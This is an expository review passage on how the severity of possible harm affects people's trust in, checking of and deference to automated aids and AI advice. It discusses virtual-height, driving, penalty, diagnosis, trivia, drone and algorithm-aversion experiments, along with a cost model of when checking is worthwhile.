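Some experiments vary the severity of potential harm without changing what participants feel. A manipulation check measures whether participants noticed or felt the intended difference. Without one, a null result could mean that severity does not matter or that nobody took the threat seriously. A check can also be too vague to help much. In a later ViRTRAS experiment, participants rated the statement "Walking over the ramp felt risky", but someone might agree because a fall would be worse or because they thought a fall was more likely. Separate questions about severity and likelihood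 would be better. Rachel Stuck has also developed scales that measure situational and relational risk separately.

A threat that works at first may become less effective with repetition. Haj-Ali and colleagues had 160 people walk along a virtual plank several hundred feet up, with a matching real plank on the laboratory floor. Over 15 trials, their anxiety fell and they walked further out. Those whose anxiety fell faster tended to increase their risk-taking faster. Eight people went as far as the task allowed on the first trial. ViRTRAS participants also rated the high ramp as less risky at the end of an experiment than at the start. A study that averages over a long session may therefore understate the effect of severity, and a check of perceived risk made only at the beginning would miss the decline.

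The last problem is how researchers measure trust. Many ask one question, such as how much the participant trusts the system from 0 to 100%. A single number cannot show whether someone doubts the system's competence or just does not want to depend on it in that situation. Kohn and colleagues also criticise researchers who invent scales without validating them, and warn that occasional ratings miss how trust changes during a task.

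Longer questionnaires are not always better. Hoesterey's dissertation on ViRTRAS tested whether trust ratings explained the link between a system's reliability and people's behaviour. Only ratings from a one-question measure did, and only when there was risk. A single question may be enough to predict behaviour but give little idea of why it changed.

### A test for any study

A reader can check most studies of severity with three questions:

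1. Did the researchers vary severity alone, with the same error rate, task, subject area and pay?
2. Did they measure whether participants felt the difference, ideally more than once?
3. Did they record what participants did, such as checking or accepting the AI's output, as well as what they said?

The studies with enough detail to judge do unevenly:

| | Severity varied alone? | Felt? | Behaviour measured? |
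|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | No, everyone saw the same scenario | One question, asked last | Yes, one route choice each |
| Sato and colleagues | Partly, a threat against no threat | Yes | Yes, attention and task performance |
| Shaw | Mostly, only the size of the fine changed | No ratings reported | Yes, interventions |
| ViRTRAS | Nearly, though height may also distract | Yes, by ratings and objective measures | Yes, readings opened |

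A study of the file-server assistant could pass all three. Two groups would review the same proposed deletions, containing the same mistakes, for the same pay. Researchers would tell one group that the files were left over from a training exercise and the other that they were a small firm's only records. Before starting and again near the end, participants would separately rate how likely a mistake was and how bad it would be. The researchers would count how many files people opened before approving a deletion. The study would still rely on a cover story, but if the second group opened more files and both groups rated mistakes as equally likely, severity would be the most natural explanation.

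## Trust and checking when a mistake would be more serious

Of the methods for simulating harm, the virtual ramp in ViRTRAS comes closest to changing only how bad a mistake would be. In an experiment published in 2023, people checked an automated aid more on a high ramp than on a low one, but said they trusted it just as much. In a driving study published in 2025, people said they trusted their car much less when the drive was riskier. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the drivers saw their car misbehave, while the people on the ramp never saw their aid make a mistake.

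### The same aid at two heights

In the height experiment, 65 people each repaired transmitters 32 times, in blocks of four, alternating between a ramp half a metre up and one 70 metres up. If they coated the ramp with the wrong alloy, it could break and they would fall in the simulation.

Each participant worked with one of two aids. For 31 people, the aid reported whether something was wrong with the atmosphere and, if so, whether the cause was chemical or energetic. This narrowed six possible hazards to three, and the participant had to open at least two instrument readings to find the right one. The other 34 people received a complete diagnosis and instructions for mixing the alloy. They could open the same two readings to confirm a hazard, or four to confirm that there was none, but they could also walk out without checking.

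Both aids were always right, though participants did not know this. The researchers told them that the system was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety.

The high ramp felt much riskier than the low one, but stated trust did not differ between the heights, either on an 11-item questionnaire or on a rating from 0 to 100%. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the ordinary variation in people's answers, was below 1 for both measures, which is what chance alone would usually produce.

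People did check more at 70 metres, opening a larger share of the necessary readings, F(1,63) = 7.32, p < .01. Height accounted for about a tenth of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared = .10), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The difference came almost entirely from people given a complete diagnosis, while those given partial help checked equally at both heights.

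People with partial help needed the readings to do the job at all, so they had little room to check less on the low ramp. The result therefore doesn't mean that partial help makes people indifferent to danger. Similarly, an administrator whose assistant lists suspicious files has to open them, whatever they contain. But if the assistant proposes to delete the files, the administrator can decide how many to open, and the severity of a mistake can affect that decision.

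People with the complete diagnosis took 42.6 seconds per repair at 70 metres and 38.7 seconds at half a metre. Walking more carefully on the high ramp could explain some of the extra time but not all of it, because they also took longer to decide before stepping out.

Participants checked less as the experiment went on, and their checking fell much more on the low ramp. The blocks alternated between heights, so participants had seen the aid perform equally well at both. The cost model can explain why the same record reduced checking by different amounts. Thirty-two repairs without a mistake show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 9%. An error rate that could be that high may be acceptable to someone who would fall half a metre, but much less so to someone who would fall 70 metres.

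People with the complete diagnosis still checked less than the others when the danger was high, although the researchers had expected them to check as much. The gap between the groups narrowed from 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre to 0.69 at 70 metres, so the greater drop made people less likely to accept a finished answer unchecked.

People given the complete diagnosis checked their aid less than people given partial help, but they also trusted it less on the early questionnaire. The researchers suggest that someone who receives a final answer may feel like a supervisor whose job is to question it, while a partial answer simply seems helpful. By the end, both groups reported similarly high trust.

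These results call for some caution. The researchers planned the sample to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small fall in trust at 70 metres. Participants also rated the same aid twice within a short time and may have wanted to give consistent answers. Finally, the researchers excluded three participants as outliers because they ignored the instruction to verify and never opened a reading in any trial. These three also relied on the aid more than anyone else in the sample. If they behaved the same way at both heights, including them would have made the average effect of height slightly smaller.

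The aid was also always correct, so participants had no mistakes to catch. The experiment shows that people look more carefully when a mistake would be worse, but not how often they would catch one by doing so.

### Riskier drives and failing automation

The drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* used a simulator with conditional automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver does something else. The driver must take over when the car signals and must notice some failures without a warning. Drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet during a 33-kilometre stretch of motorway, but remained responsible for safety.

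The first drive was in sunshine with highly reliable automation. The second combined three kinds of risk:

- Heavy rain reduced visibility.
- The car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times.
- The researchers said that half of the driver's payment depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount afterwards.

The researchers asked drivers to rate their trust aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times in each drive. They also used eye-tracking glasses to record where drivers looked, and counted how often drivers switched the automation off.

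Average trust fell from 5.72 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second. Drivers took control an average of 3.32 times, up from 1.32, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. These large differences all suggest greater caution. The takeover counts cover 34 of the 40 drivers, and the eye-tracking results cover 33.

Every driver did the low-risk drive first. *How Can I Trust You?* defends this order by arguing that trust usually grows with use, which would have raised trust in the second drive and worked against the result. This reasonably answers one objection, but after 15 minutes of smooth driving, a swerve may have seemed more alarming than at the start, and drivers may have grown bored with the videos.

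In a third drive, the researchers made the automation fail without adding rain or threatening the drivers' pay. The car swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened about two and four minutes into the drive for half of the drivers, and about ten and twelve minutes in for the other half.

Trust dropped immediately after the first failure. The researchers tracked its recovery in the early-failure group, which had enough of the drive left to observe it. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered over the next few ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the first failure, then returned to the video. Their attention returned to normal about as quickly as it had changed, while trust took longer to rebuild than to fall. However, the eye-tracking data came in one-minute blocks, which could easily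 hide a short delay.

Trust fell by 31% of its previous level after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected early failures to reduce trust more, because new users understand the system less and so are less able to explain a failure. With 20 drivers in each group, the test was rough, and the results are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by about 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by about 12 points less. All the drivers had also already seen the car swerve in the rain, so even those who experienced an early failure were not complete beginners.

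Earlier experiments with other kinds of automation had disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, which *How Can I Trust You?* attributes to how researchers measured trust. If people fill in a questionnaire at the end, a late failure looks more damaging because it is still fresh in their minds. If researchers add up ratings from the whole session, an early failure looks worse because the total includes more of the slow recovery.

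### Why stated trust fell in only one study

The swerves are the most convincing explanation. They made the second drive seem more dangerous, but they were also evidence that the car was bad at staying in its lane.

Suppose a reliable car swerves on average once every 100 minutes and a faulty one once every 5 minutes. Four swerves in a 15-minute drive are then about 9,000 times as likely if the car is faulty. A driver who starts 99% sure that the car is reliable should be about 99% sure that it is faulty after four swerves, however bad a crash would be. By contrast, standing 70 metres above the ground gives a person no reason to doubt an aid's diagnosis of the atmosphere.

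The failure drives support this explanation. Trust fell by about a third after a strong swerve, even without rain or a threat to participants' pay. Average trust also differed by about a third between the low-risk and high-risk drives. This match is probably a coincidence because the failures involved much stronger swerves, but swerving alone can clearly cause a drop of this size.

The researchers also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation, so that people wouldn't treat the three drives as one long session. But this meant drivers had no reason to carry over their good opinion of the first version to a second one that kept swerving. They may have given the automation a low rating in the rain simply because that version was worse.

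The timing of the questions and the rain could have lowered the ratings further. The researchers asked drivers to rate their trust 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each slight swerve, so half of the ratings in the high-risk drive came just after a swerve. Rain may also have given drivers good reason to expect worse performance, since heavy rain can make it hard for cameras to detect lane markings.

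The wording of the question may matter too. The drivers rated how much they trusted the system "at the moment", and someone might give a low rating because the moment seems dangerous. *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* shows that it is useful to ask about the system and the situation separately. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked people driving on real roads how much they trusted each. Trust in the situation was about 8 percentage points higher than trust in the automation, presumably because drivers were confident that they could cope.

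Trust in the automation did not differ across quiet motorways, busy motorways and a narrow road with bends, but drivers said they were less comfortable using it in unstable traffic and on roundabouts. People can apparently trust a system just as much and still not want to use it everywhere. This agrees with the height experiment, although the road study varied traffic and difficulty more clearly than crash severity.

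The swerves also complicate the results on behaviour. Drivers took control two more times on average in a drive that contained four extra swerves, so many of the takeovers may have been direct responses to the car leaving its path. It also makes sense for drivers to look at the road more if the car seems unreliable. *How Can I Trust You?* concludes that drivers respond appropriately to risk, which seems right if risk includes the chance of a failure, but the results are much weaker evidence that drivers respond to severity.

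The paper cites a desk-based driving game that comes closer to testing the effect of severity. Players took manual control more often in extreme scenes, such as ones with burning cars or corpses on the road. But a burning car suggests both that crashes happen on that road and that they are severe, so the game doesn't isolate severity.

To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the rainy drive without swerves and tell drivers that the automation was the same as before. If trust still fell by two points, the danger of the situation would be a more plausible cause. Researchers could also test the swerves in sunny weather. If the explanation above is right, most of the fall in trust would disappear in the rainy drive without swerves but remain in the sunny drive with them.

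*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, including an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues that found the reverse of the height experiment. Higher risk affected stated trust more than actual reliance. But this was a fall in trust in AI relative to trust in human advice, so it may reflect a preference for one adviser over the other as much as a changed opinion of the AI.

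### When mistakes cost money

Other experiments charged participants for mistakes, which is less frightening than a virtual fall but easier to compare with the cost model.

Sixteen adults aged 65 to 74 and 16 aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid while experimenters varied the penalty for a wrong answer and the burden of checking. The experimenters defined reliance as agreeing with the aid without doing the count. Participants relied on the aid less as the penalty for a wrong answer increased, as the cost model predicts.

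The younger adults adjusted their reliance more than the older adults, who may have found it harder to keep track of changing costs. The researchers recommended that designers state such costs explicitly. Participants also tended to rely on the aid too little overall, so although they were right to become more cautious when mistakes were expensive, some of that extra caution may have been unnecessary.

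In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants did a more complex task. They chose the best unmanned vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. Financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a penalty.

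When the stakes were high, people used the calculator more, reported a higher workload, and were more likely to reject incorrect advice. Unlike the height experiment, this one could show whether people caught the aid's mistakes, because the aid made real ones. The extra effort seems to have been worthwhile in that people caught more of these mistakes, although a full accounting would also subtract the calculator penalties and any good advice that people wrongly rejected.

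Loft and colleagues also varied transparency, or how much information the aid gave about its reasoning. People with the more transparent aid checked less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate, but Loft and colleagues consider the reduced checking and time a benefit because accuracy did not fall. That is fair if the aid's explanation gave people the information they would otherwise have calculated. But a clear explanation can be wrong, and people who rely on it instead of checking independently may then miss a serious mistake.

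A later experiment by a team that included two of the same researchers did not replicate the effect of risk. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) had 73 students make 150 vehicle choices with help from an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each mission was labelled as "Low" risk in blue or "High" risk in red, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost students more of a bonus worth up to 30 Australian dollars. Risk had no significant effect on how often students accepted good advice or rejected bad advice, or on how long they took.

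On 50 of the missions, students could choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see. They asked for more detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. They tended to ask for it on missions they had rated as harder, with an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10 when they chose more detail and 3.86 when they did not. Students therefore put in extra effort when they thought they might get the answer wrong, and the seriousness of a mistake made little difference.

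This is a serious failure to replicate, though differences between the two experiments might explain it. In the earlier one, participants could act on their concern by using a calculator. In the later one, they could ask for more of the aid's reasoning and compare it with the map, a less obvious way to check. Participants in the later experiment also had at most 24 seconds to decide after seeing the advice, so those who wanted to be more careful may have lacked the time.

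The students may also not have cared much about the difference in pay. Tatasciore and colleagues think this unlikely because the same method had worked before. That argument is not very strong, since the new result puts in doubt whether the method works reliably. Asking the students to rate how serious each mistake felt would have helped to settle the question. The researchers dropped the risk labels in their second experiment, so it offers no further test.

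### Whether severity makes trust matter more

Severity could also affect how closely behaviour follows trust. Two people who trust an assistant to different degrees might treat it the same way when a mistake would be minor, but very differently when a mistake would be serious.

The flight-task experiment by Chancey and colleagues offers some evidence for this. The system's errors affected behaviour through components of trust only in the group threatened with a longer session. In that group, false alarms affected compliance through people's views of the system's purpose, and reliance through their views of its process.

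*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), the dissertation behind the experiment, suggests an order for these judgements. People seemed to start from how well the system performed, which shaped their views of its process and purpose, and these views then affected their behaviour. Misses did not affect reliance through any component of trust. Pilots may have noticed that the system gave no alert when it should have, and responded without forming a wider opinion of it.

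In an earlier study, Wiczorek and Manzey varied the reliability of an alarm. People's estimates of its reliability predicted how often they responded, but trust did not explain the connection. Chancey and colleagues propose that people need to face a real choice and recognise a risk before trust will guide what they do. Similarly, in Hoesterey's dissertation on ViRTRAS, one-question trust ratings explained behaviour only when there was risk.

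The cost model can produce this pattern without any special psychological effect of danger. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of mistakes. A trusting user thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a doubtful user thinks it is wrong 20% of the time. Since a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs, the two users should behave as follows:

| Loss from an uncaught mistake | Trusting user | Doubtful user |
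|---|---|---|
| Less than 12.5 minutes | Skips the check | Skips the check |
| 12.5 to 250 minutes | Skips the check | Checks |
| More than 250 minutes | Checks | Checks |

In the top row, the two users differ greatly in trust but behave identically, so a researcher would find no link between trust and checking. The link appears in the middle row and disappears again in the bottom row, where even the trusting user has too much to lose to skip checking. On this account, raising severity strengthens the link only up to a point, beyond which everyone is likely to check regardless of trust.

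The experiments so far cannot test the whole pattern because they compare only two levels of risk, and a longer session is a mild threat. A full test would need at least three levels, with the highest serious enough that almost everyone checks. If trust still strongly predicted checking at that level, the cost model would be incomplete.

Chancey and colleagues also had few participants for this kind of analysis, since splitting 88 people by risk and type of error left about 22 in each combination. A link that is significant in one group but not in another may not differ reliably between the two. Because the researchers measured trust but did not experimentally vary it, something else, such as a person's attention to the alarms, could have influenced both their trust ratings and their behaviour.

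The best-supported conclusion is that severity mainly affects behaviour. People checked more on the high ramp, but their stated trust stayed the same. Heavier penalties for mistakes made people rely less on an aid in two experiments, though a third found no effect. Severity could plausibly also affect the link between trust and behaviour, but this may just result from people deciding when a check is worth the effort.

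Little evidence suggests that severity alone changes what people believe about a system's competence. Belief did change in the driving study, but the riskier drive also contained good evidence that the car was worse. Outside the laboratory, greater potential harm and reasons to doubt a system's competence often occur together. A doctor may reasonably suspect that an AI assistant is less accurate with a rare and dangerous drug because its training included fewer examples of the drug's use. The drug's danger and the assistant's suspected inaccuracy would both be reasons to check the dose, but only the suspected inaccuracy would be a reason to trust the assistant less.

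## Why people may defer to wrong advice when stakes are high

In most experiments so far, people with more to lose either behaved more cautiously or showed no clear change. But *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust* (Johnson, 2025) reports that people facing higher stakes followed an AI's wrong advice more often, even though they took longer to decide.

### Diagnosing invented creatures

Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in "Blockies", virtual animals built from blocks. A Blocky has the disease if its X-ray shows at least two of four symptoms: a strongly bent spine, misshapen main bones, a marked difference between its two sets of bones, and stretched arms. Healthy Blockies may show one symptom. Most of them have some bend in the spine, so participants had to judge how much bending counted as a symptom.

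After a tutorial and a practice session that showed the correct answers, participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone. They then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendations. The AI was a real image classifier that was right on 28 X-rays and wrong on 12. It had been about 90% accurate on ordinary Blockies, but Johnson posed these in unusual positions so that it would make more mistakes.

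The two groups differed in several ways:

| | Low stakes (24 people) | High stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with simple treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment that distresses misdiagnosed Blockies |
| Largest bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | Above 90% |
| Accuracy needed for any bonus | Above 60% | 75% |
| On-screen reminders | None | The harm from a misdiagnosis, and the bonus rule |

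When the AI gave advice, the high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each diagnosis than the other group. The groups' times did not differ when participants worked alone, so the stakes seem to have affected how people dealt with the advice rather than how long they looked at X-rays in general. Both groups were faster with the AI than without it, but the high-stakes group saved less time.

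The extra time did not make the high-stakes group more accurate. They followed wrong advice more often (r = 0.27, which Johnson calls a medium effect), although both groups had a median trust score of 3.75.

Taking longer did not necessarily cause the mistakes. Within the high-stakes group, the slowest decisions could have been the ones where people caught the AI's errors. A researcher has to compare slow and fast decisions within each group to find out whether extra time helps or hurts, and whether that depends on the stakes.

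### Measuring overreliance

Johnson measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that a participant agreed with. But a Blocky is either sick or healthy, so this measure also includes mistakes the participant would have made without the AI.

Two finer measures use the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the person then switched. Researchers can turn these counts into two rates:

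- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

Suppose a participant working alone misdiagnoses 4 of the 12 X-rays that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, they misdiagnose the same 4 plus 3 more. Their overreliance is 7/12, or 58%, but the advice changed only 3 answers. Their relative self-reliance is 5/8, or 63%, because they kept 5 of the 8 answers they had right.

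Both groups did worse on these 12 X-rays when they saw the wrong advice than in the round without AI, and the high-stakes group did even worse, so the advice probably misled people who would otherwise have been right.

### Weaknesses in the result

The statistical evidence is thin. With 52 people, an effect of r = 0.27 is on the border of significance, and the groups did not differ on the other three performance measures. Johnson had also predicted the opposite effect. For the timing result, Johnson reports a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 as significant, but a difference of that size would normally give a p-value of about .12. Either one of the figures is wrong or the effect size was calculated in an unusual way.

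Johnson recruited 60 people, then removed seven who finished in under 20 minutes and one whose data were corrupted. If the groups began with 30 people each, the low-stakes group lost six and the high-stakes group lost two. Removing more careless people from the low-stakes group could have made that group look better at resisting bad advice.

Even if the effect is real, the severity of the disease may not be the cause, because the story, the size of the bonus and the accuracy target all changed together. Somebody who copied the AI every time would score 70%, which earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. High-stakes participants therefore had a financial reason to try to beat the AI. But if they thought they had no chance of reaching 90% alone, they may have seen the AI as their best hope. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues more generally that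 systematic overreliance comes not only from users but also from badly designed incentives.

It is also unclear whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Both groups gave the importance of an accurate diagnosis a median rating of 5. If that was the top of the scale, the question could not have detected a difference. Johnson plausibly takes the high-stakes group's longer decision times as a sign that they cared more, but people also slow down when they are confused.

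### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis. In real work, a person who is unsure can often decline to answer, which may be safest when a mistake would be serious.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers picked details that the AI almost always got wrong.

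In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added money. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The researchers expected these stakes to make people decline more often, but less so when AI was available. The AI advice was optional in the first two of these experiments and appeared automatically in the third. The share of questions that people declined was:

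| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, told the stakes once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| 843 people, reminded at each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| 853 people, shown advice automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

The AI reduced declining by about as much with money at stake as without it, and the difference was not significant in any of the three experiments.

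In the first of the three experiments, average confidence without AI rose from 30 to 38 out of 100 when money was at stake. With AI, it was 76 when no money was at stake and 74 when it was, a difference that could easily be chance.

These confidence ratings help explain why people kept answering. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. People who felt 74% sure would therefore expect to gain by answering, but those with AI and money at stake answered only 17% of the questions correctly. They lost about 38 cents each on average, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. The money gave people a reason to decline questions they were likely to get wrong, but it did not help them identify those questions.

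Stakes also had a good effect, which seems to conflict with Johnson's result. With stakes, people asked for the AI's advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the first of the three experiments), and those with access to AI gave more correct answers in all three. Looking answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, might explain the improvement, but it should also have helped people without AI, who did not improve in the last two experiments.

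However, the AI was nearly always wrong, so any reduction in reliance would raise accuracy. The experiments therefore cannot show whether higher stakes helped people tell good advice from bad. Also, a wrong answer hurt nobody and the sums were tiny, although the possible gain of 60 cents was more than the base payment of £0.30.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a far graver scenario. Participants acted as drone operators who had to kill enemies and spare civilians. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike, and told them that letting enemies escape would also lead to civilian deaths.

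Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol.
2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It had described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random.
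4. The participant answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a robot that was either physically present or projected on a screen. They followed it to the same extent either way. In the second, 423 people worked online with robots that varied in how humanlike they were. When the robot disagreed with them, participants in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, they changed it 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to kill about as often as their identifications.

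Holbrook and colleagues told every participant the same grave story, so their experiments show that such a story does not prevent overtrust, but they cannot show that higher stakes *increase* deference. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, though wrong AI predictions have also misled nurses.

One result hints that the kind of harm affects whether people defer. People were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests they were reluctant to kill on the robot's advice. But the two types of mistake differed in more than severity, since one involved firing a missile and the other involved doing nothing.

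Under the cost model, grave harm alone is no reason to prefer one's own judgement, so participants' behaviour looks less reckless. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), and their own as 2.9. It made sense to follow the robot if they believed it was better at the task, but that belief was mistaken.

The robot's record gave them little help in judging its accuracy. It disagreed with them in 6 of the 12 rounds, while a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about 4. Few people would notice that difference, particularly when nobody told them which answers were right.

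### Possible reasons for deferring

**Doubt about one's own judgement.** Someone with a lot to lose may re-examine their answer, find that they are unsure, and turn to an adviser who seems more certain. There is good evidence that people who are less confident in their own answer defer more often. In the first drone experiment, initial confidence averaged 49% among people who deferred to the robot, compared with 66% among those who did not. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks to more overreliance, including the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

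It is less clear that high stakes *create* doubt. In the film experiment that measured confidence, high stakes made people without AI more confident and did not significantly change the confidence of those with AI. Perhaps people are equally unsure at low stakes but care less about it, so they stick with their first guess.

An older experiment on conformity between people supports that version. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996), actors gave wrong answers in front of participants. When accuracy earned a reward, participants went along with the actors less on easy tasks but more on hard ones. In one hard task, participants saw a suspect for one second and then tried to pick him out of a line-up. They conformed 51% of the time when they thought the task was important and 35% when they did not. People may fear standing out from a group more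 than disagreeing with software, so this is only indirect evidence about AI.

**Shared responsibility.** Following an AI may feel safer because the AI would share the blame for a mistake. This could matter a great deal in a hospital, but Johnson's participants had nobody to answer to, and their patients were imaginary. In the drone experiments, the robot stressed that the decision was the participant's, yet most people still deferred to it when it disagreed. Those who thought the robot was more intelligent deferred more often, which suggests that they believed it was right. They may also have wanted to share the blame, but the experiments did not measure this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automation.

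Fear or haste could leave people with less attention for judging advice. Haste does not fit Johnson's result, because the high-stakes group took longer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested time pressure with reasoning puzzles and an AI chat that was sometimes wrong. People who consulted the AI solved fewer puzzles under a 30-second limit, but they were not more likely to follow its wrong answers (72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it). *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes earlier work in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

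Fear is still a possible explanation for why people defer to wrong advice when stakes are high. Johnson's high-stakes group saw constant reminders of the consequences of a misdiagnosis, which could have distracted them. A study could test this by measuring stress during the task, such as by tracking heart rate.

Doubt currently has the most support of the three explanations, mainly as a reason people follow wrong advice at all. The evidence that it explains an effect of *stakes* is weaker.

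### When trying harder does not help

More effort catches more mistakes only if the person has some way to find them. The experiments mostly fit this idea:

| Task | Could effort settle the answer? | Effect of higher stakes on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Yes, by tracing the path | Less |
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | Yes, by working them out | Less |
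| Vehicle choices (Loft and colleagues) | Yes, with a calculator | Less |
| Film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Only if the person remembered them | Probably less |
| Line-up after a one-second view (Baron and colleagues) | No | More |
| Blocky X-rays (Johnson) | Only partly | More |

The clearest contrast with the Blockies is the mazes, where a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent reduced overreliance. Anyone who traced the AI's proposed path could see whether it went through a wall. When Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted in blue the part of the path after it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

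In the puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. It also accepted slightly more of the AI's right answers, so it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The feedback may have mattered as much as the money, because it showed participants that the AI made mistakes.

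By contrast, a Johnson participant who spent another minute on an X-ray was still looking at the same image. They could use the time to decide whom to believe, or to look for signs that the AI was right. An ambiguous spine can easily start to look bent once the AI has labeled the animal sick. Johnson did not test this, but it would explain how people could look longer and be misled more.

Another, more charitable explanation is that people who badly want to be right may overcome their usual habit of giving advice too little weight, and so accept more of it, both good and bad. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

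Suppose a participant working alone diagnoses 60% of the Blockies correctly, and does equally well on the X-rays that the AI gets right and wrong. They cannot tell good advice from bad, so they follow the AI in a fixed share of the cases where it disagrees with them:

| Share of disagreements in which they follow the AI | Wrong advice followed | Correct diagnoses out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24 |
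| Half | 70% | 26 |
| Three quarters | 85% | 27 |
| All | 100% | 28 |

Overreliance rises down the table, but so does accuracy, because the AI is right more often than the participant. Greater overreliance can therefore be a side effect of a reasonable policy. A gain of one diagnosis in 40 would be far too small to detect with 52 people. However, if this explanation were right, the high-stakes group should also have accepted more of the AI's correct advice, and Johnson found no significant difference in how often they did.

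Whichever explanation is right, telling people that a decision is serious will not help them judge individual pieces of advice if they have no new information. A doctor who doubts an AI's proposed dose can recalculate it and may find a mistake. But if the doctor doubts the AI's reading of a faint shadow on a scan, looking longer may help very little, and a second scan or a biopsy would be a better use of effort.

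## How serious harm affects the choice between human and AI, and the assignment of blame

In most of the experiments so far, researchers assigned participants to work with an AI. Outside the laboratory, people often make that choice themselves, such as when a company either hires a consultant or buys software. If the work goes wrong, somebody has to decide who was at fault. The threat of serious harm seems to make some people more likely to choose a human, but it may make little difference to how they divide the blame.

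### Choosing an expert or an algorithm

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business and choose whether a human expert or an algorithm would provide a service to customers. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. They drew the result from a pack of ten playing cards, so they could see that nobody had rigged the odds.

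Each student saw only one of six services. Three were driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files, where a mistake could kill somebody or send them to prison. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

Students chose the algorithm less often for a grave service (51%) than for a trivial one (71%, p = .014). Filiz and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought students would think harder about the grave services. They call the result a tragedy because people turned down the better option most often where failure would do the most damage. Under the cost model, severity alone does not justify rejecting the algorithm.

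However, the services differed in much more than gravity, as the researchers acknowledge. Some are more familiar than others, some raise moral questions, and computers were already much better established in weather forecasting than in driving. Students may also have doubted the stated success rates, since a chauffeur who failed on four trips out of ten would not stay in business for long. Those who relied on general knowledge instead had good reason in 2020 to prefer a human driver and a computer's weather forecast.

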